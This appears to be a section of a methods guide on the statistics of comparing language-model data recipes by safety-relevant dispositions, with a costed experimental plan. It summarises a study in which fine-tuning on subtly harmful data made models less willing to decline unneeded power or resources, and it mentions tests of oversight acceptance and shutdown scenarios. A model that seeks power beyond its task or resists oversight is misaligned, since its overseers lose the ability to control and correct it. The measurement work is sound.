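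A test based only on the order of the scores does not assume that they are normally distributed. If two recipes have the same effect, every way of dividing the ranked scores between them is equally likely. With three runs per recipe there are 20 ways, and in two of them every run of one recipe scores higher than every run of the other. This complete separation happens by chance 10% of the time, so three runs per recipe can never reach the 5% level. With four runs per recipe the chance is 2 in 70, or 2.9%, and with five it is 0.8%. The five runs on each corpus in *ReScraper* passed this test on capability, because the lowest CORE score for one corpus was 0.148 and the highest for the other was 0.145.

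### Dividing the budget between questions and runs

For a model that scores near 50%, the standard error from N items is 50/√N points, which equals the run noise of 3.44 points when N is about 210. If both recipes' models answer the same items and disagree on a quarter of them, the two kinds of noise are equal at about 105 items. With more than several hundred items, most of the noise comes from training.

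Suppose a developer has one run per recipe and 400 shared items, and the two models disagree on a quarter of the items. The variance of the difference is 6.3 squared points from the items and 23.7 from the runs, which gives a detectable gap of 15.3 points. Using 4,000 items lowers the gap to 13.8 points. Keeping the 400 items and training a second model on each recipe instead lowers it to 10.8 points.

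Testing a model on more items takes very little compute. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), which compared pretraining on different kinds of web text, each 1.71-billion-parameter model took 10,752 GPU hours to train, and each evaluation took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The main cost of a longer test is writing and checking the scenarios. If a good scenario costs $5 (an invented figure), 3,600 more of them cost $18,000. Chang and colleagues used about 745 Nvidia H200 GPU hours to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model. At $2 per GPU hour, the price assumed in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), one more run of each of two recipes costs about $3,000. In this example, the extra runs are cheaper and more useful than the extra scenarios. More items are worth paying for mainly when small models guess on most of them, because guessing shrinks the gap between the recipes.

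A refusal test brings another choice, because the developer can give one base model assistant training several times with different seeds. For B base models with K seeds each, Chang and colleagues give the variance of a recipe's average as:

variance = base-model variance / B + seed variance / (B × K)

Their standard deviations were 2.7 points for the base model and 2.1 for the seed. Repeating assistant training four times on one base model lowers the standard error only from 3.44 to 2.93 points, while a second base model lowers it to 2.43. With fewer than 8 base models, no number of seeds would bring it down to 1 point. But assistant training took only 29.9 H200-hours per model, about 4% as much as pretraining. Minimising the variance for a fixed amount of compute gives the best number of seeds per base model:

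K = √((2.1² / 2.7²) × (745 / 31.8)) ≈ 3.8

The 31.8 hours include about 1.9 hours for generating and judging responses. Four seeds per base model is therefore close to the best use of the compute, although Chang and colleagues could not show that the base-model variance is larger than the seed variance.

### Calibrating the test

A power calculation shows what a test should be able to detect if its assumptions hold. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a direct check of this, modelled on how laboratories check a scale. He tested whether further training had changed the dispositions of two finished models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The main tests covered self-interest (whether a model declines power or resources that its task doesn't need) and acceptance of human oversight, with 30 questions each. Another model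 rewrote every question in six ways.

The *null test* compares a model with itself. Each model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan created the *known doses* by fine-tuning copies of each model on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful ones. When Qwen answered without writing out its reasoning, the rate of acceptable self-interest answers fell by 5 points with 25% harmful data, 15 points with 50% and 43 points with 100%. With reasoning switched on, no drop was detectable up to 75%. Because the doses were known, this result shows that the test missed a real change when reasoning was on.

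Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit and calculates intervals by resampling whole questions with all six versions. In his data, the correlation between versions multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so at worst a model's 360 replies on one test were worth about 120 independent ones. The number of questions needed depends on the model. Qwen gave acceptable self-interest answers about 95% of the time with reasoning on, and 30 questions were enough to detect a change of about 3 points. Llama did so about 63% of the time, and with the same questions the smallest detectable change was about 8 to 11 points.

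When Kaplan finds no significant change, he reports how large a change the comparison could have missed. His *equivalence bound* is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning on and 75% harmful data, the measured change was −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is ±2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the change was −2.2 points and the bound was ±8.6. Neither change is significant, but only the Qwen result rules out a change of 5 points.

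This method compares versions of given models, not pretraining runs, so its intervals leave out most of the noise that matters for data recipes. Kaplan repeated only three of the fine-tuning runs with a second seed. The behavioural results agreed within their intervals, but some traits measured from the models' internal activations differed between seeds by about 20% of the full effect. Resampling the test prompts changed those measurements by only 1 to 3%.

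All of the checks can be adapted to pretraining. The null test would compare different runs of the *same recipe*, and DataDecide's released models already provide 75 such pairs at 1 billion parameters. If paired runs disagreed on a quarter of 1,000 shared items, and a developer calculated error bars from those items alone, run noise of 3.44 points would make about 54% of the comparisons look significant even though the runs used the same data. To test a known dose, the developer could add a set amount of text about a behaviour to the training data for one copy of a model. A bound on "no change" would have to include run noise. If the observed gap were zero, the bound would be 8 points with one run per recipe, which is twice the typical gap between recipes, and 4.6 points with three.

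### Many traits and many recipes

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison. If a developer compares two identical recipes on eight independent traits, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Comparing all 25 of DataDecide's recipes on one trait takes 300 pairwise comparisons, and about 15 would look significant even if all the recipes had the same effect.

*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that runs every pairwise comparison and corrects for all of them, not just those a researcher wants to report. One method, Holm's, ranks m results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value must be below 5%/m, the next below 5%/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The library also offers the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the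 expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It is better suited to an early search for traits worth a proper experiment.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs an experiment needs. With ten comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.5%, which raises the detectable gap from 2.80 to about 3.65 standard errors. Detecting the same gap as before takes about 1.7 times as many runs. A developer who names one main trait in advance doesn't need the extra runs.

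False positives from the same runs also tend to occur together. If a recipe has only one run and the resulting model refuses unusually often by chance, the recipe will look different from all 24 others. A seed could shift several related traits at once, so if a refusal test and a power-seeking test agree on the same models, that is weaker evidence than it seems, and an independent check requires new runs.

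Averaging all the traits into one score would avoid the corrections but could hide a real effect. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, the average over seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points. When he measured the two dimensions that had moved most again with new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points. He notes that some shrinkage is expected when a researcher selects a trait because its first result was large. A developer who searches many traits on one set of runs should confirm the best candidate on new questions and also on new runs, since noise between runs is usually larger than noise between questions.

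### A plan for two recipes at 1 billion parameters

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two recipes produces models that refuse harmful requests more often, and to detect a 5-point gap. Refusal is the sensible main measure because it is the only disposition with a good estimate of run noise at this size. Each model trains on 100 billion tokens, as in DataDecide.

The developer trains six base models on each recipe, all with different seeds, and runs assistant training four separate times from each base model. The standard error for a base model is then 2.93 points, and the difference between the recipes has a standard error of 2.93 × √(2/6), or 1.7 points. The detectable gap is 4.7 points if the noise is known in advance and 5.3 if it has to be estimated from these runs. Eight base models per recipe with one assistant training run each would do about as well but take nearly 2,000 more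 GPU hours.

Before training anything, the developer writes down the prompts, the judge, the main comparison and the 5-point target. The base models can also answer 600 separately written shutdown scenarios, in both answer orders and with four cues. Nobody knows how much results on that test vary between training runs, so the developer first tries it on DataDecide's 75 released models and treats the test as exploratory. It is also worth auditing the scenarios at this stage and removing any that are mislabelled, as Minder and colleagues did with their two-option dilemmas.

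To check whether the refusal test can detect a known difference in training data, the developer makes two copies of one finished base model. One trains on another billion tokens that include many examples of assistants refusing harmful requests, and the other trains on a billion tokens of ordinary web text. If the test shows no clear difference between the copies after assistant training, it is unlikely to distinguish models trained on two different web corpora.

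| Step | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Trying the shutdown test on 75 released models | At most 140 |
| 12 pretraining runs, 745 hours each | 8,940 |
| 48 rounds of assistant training, 29.9 hours each | 1,435 |
| Generating and judging responses from 48 models | 90 |
| Known dose, two copies | 78 |
| Total | About 10,700 |

At $2 per GPU hour, this costs about $21,000, and one machine with eight GPUs would take about 56 days. The pretraining figure agrees with other reports. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) estimates that Pythia-1B, a model of the same size, takes four days on eight H100s, or 768 GPU hours. Gao and colleagues used 1,536 H100-hours to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, which scales down to about 600 H100-hours. The whole plan would take about 1.5% of the GPU hours that Li and colleagues spent on 7-billion-parameter models for DCLM.

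If one of the recipes is among DataDecide's 25, three of its runs already exist, which saves about 2,200 hours. Smaller models would save much more, but they may be too weak for this test. On the judge's scale, Chang and colleagues found that models trained on one recipe failed to refuse 49% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 70% at 300 million and 78% at 150 million. The higher rates in smaller models leave less room for recipes to differ.

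The developer should alternate training runs between the two recipes, so that a change in hardware or software affects both, and should test all the models on the same server, because Kaplan found that one unchanged model's readings varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The developer then averages the four versions of each base model into one score and compares the six scores for one recipe with the six for the other. Treating the 24 models per recipe as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 1.7.

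If the noise is as expected and the observed gap is 6 points, the 95% interval is about 2 to 10 points, and the developer can conclude that the recipes differ. If the observed gap is 1 point, the 90% interval is about −2 to +4, so any difference on this test is probably smaller than about 4 points. An observed gap of 3 points would be inconclusive, because the 95% interval is about −1 to +7. Reliably detecting a true gap of 3 points would take about 15 base models per recipe and roughly 26,000 H200-hours.
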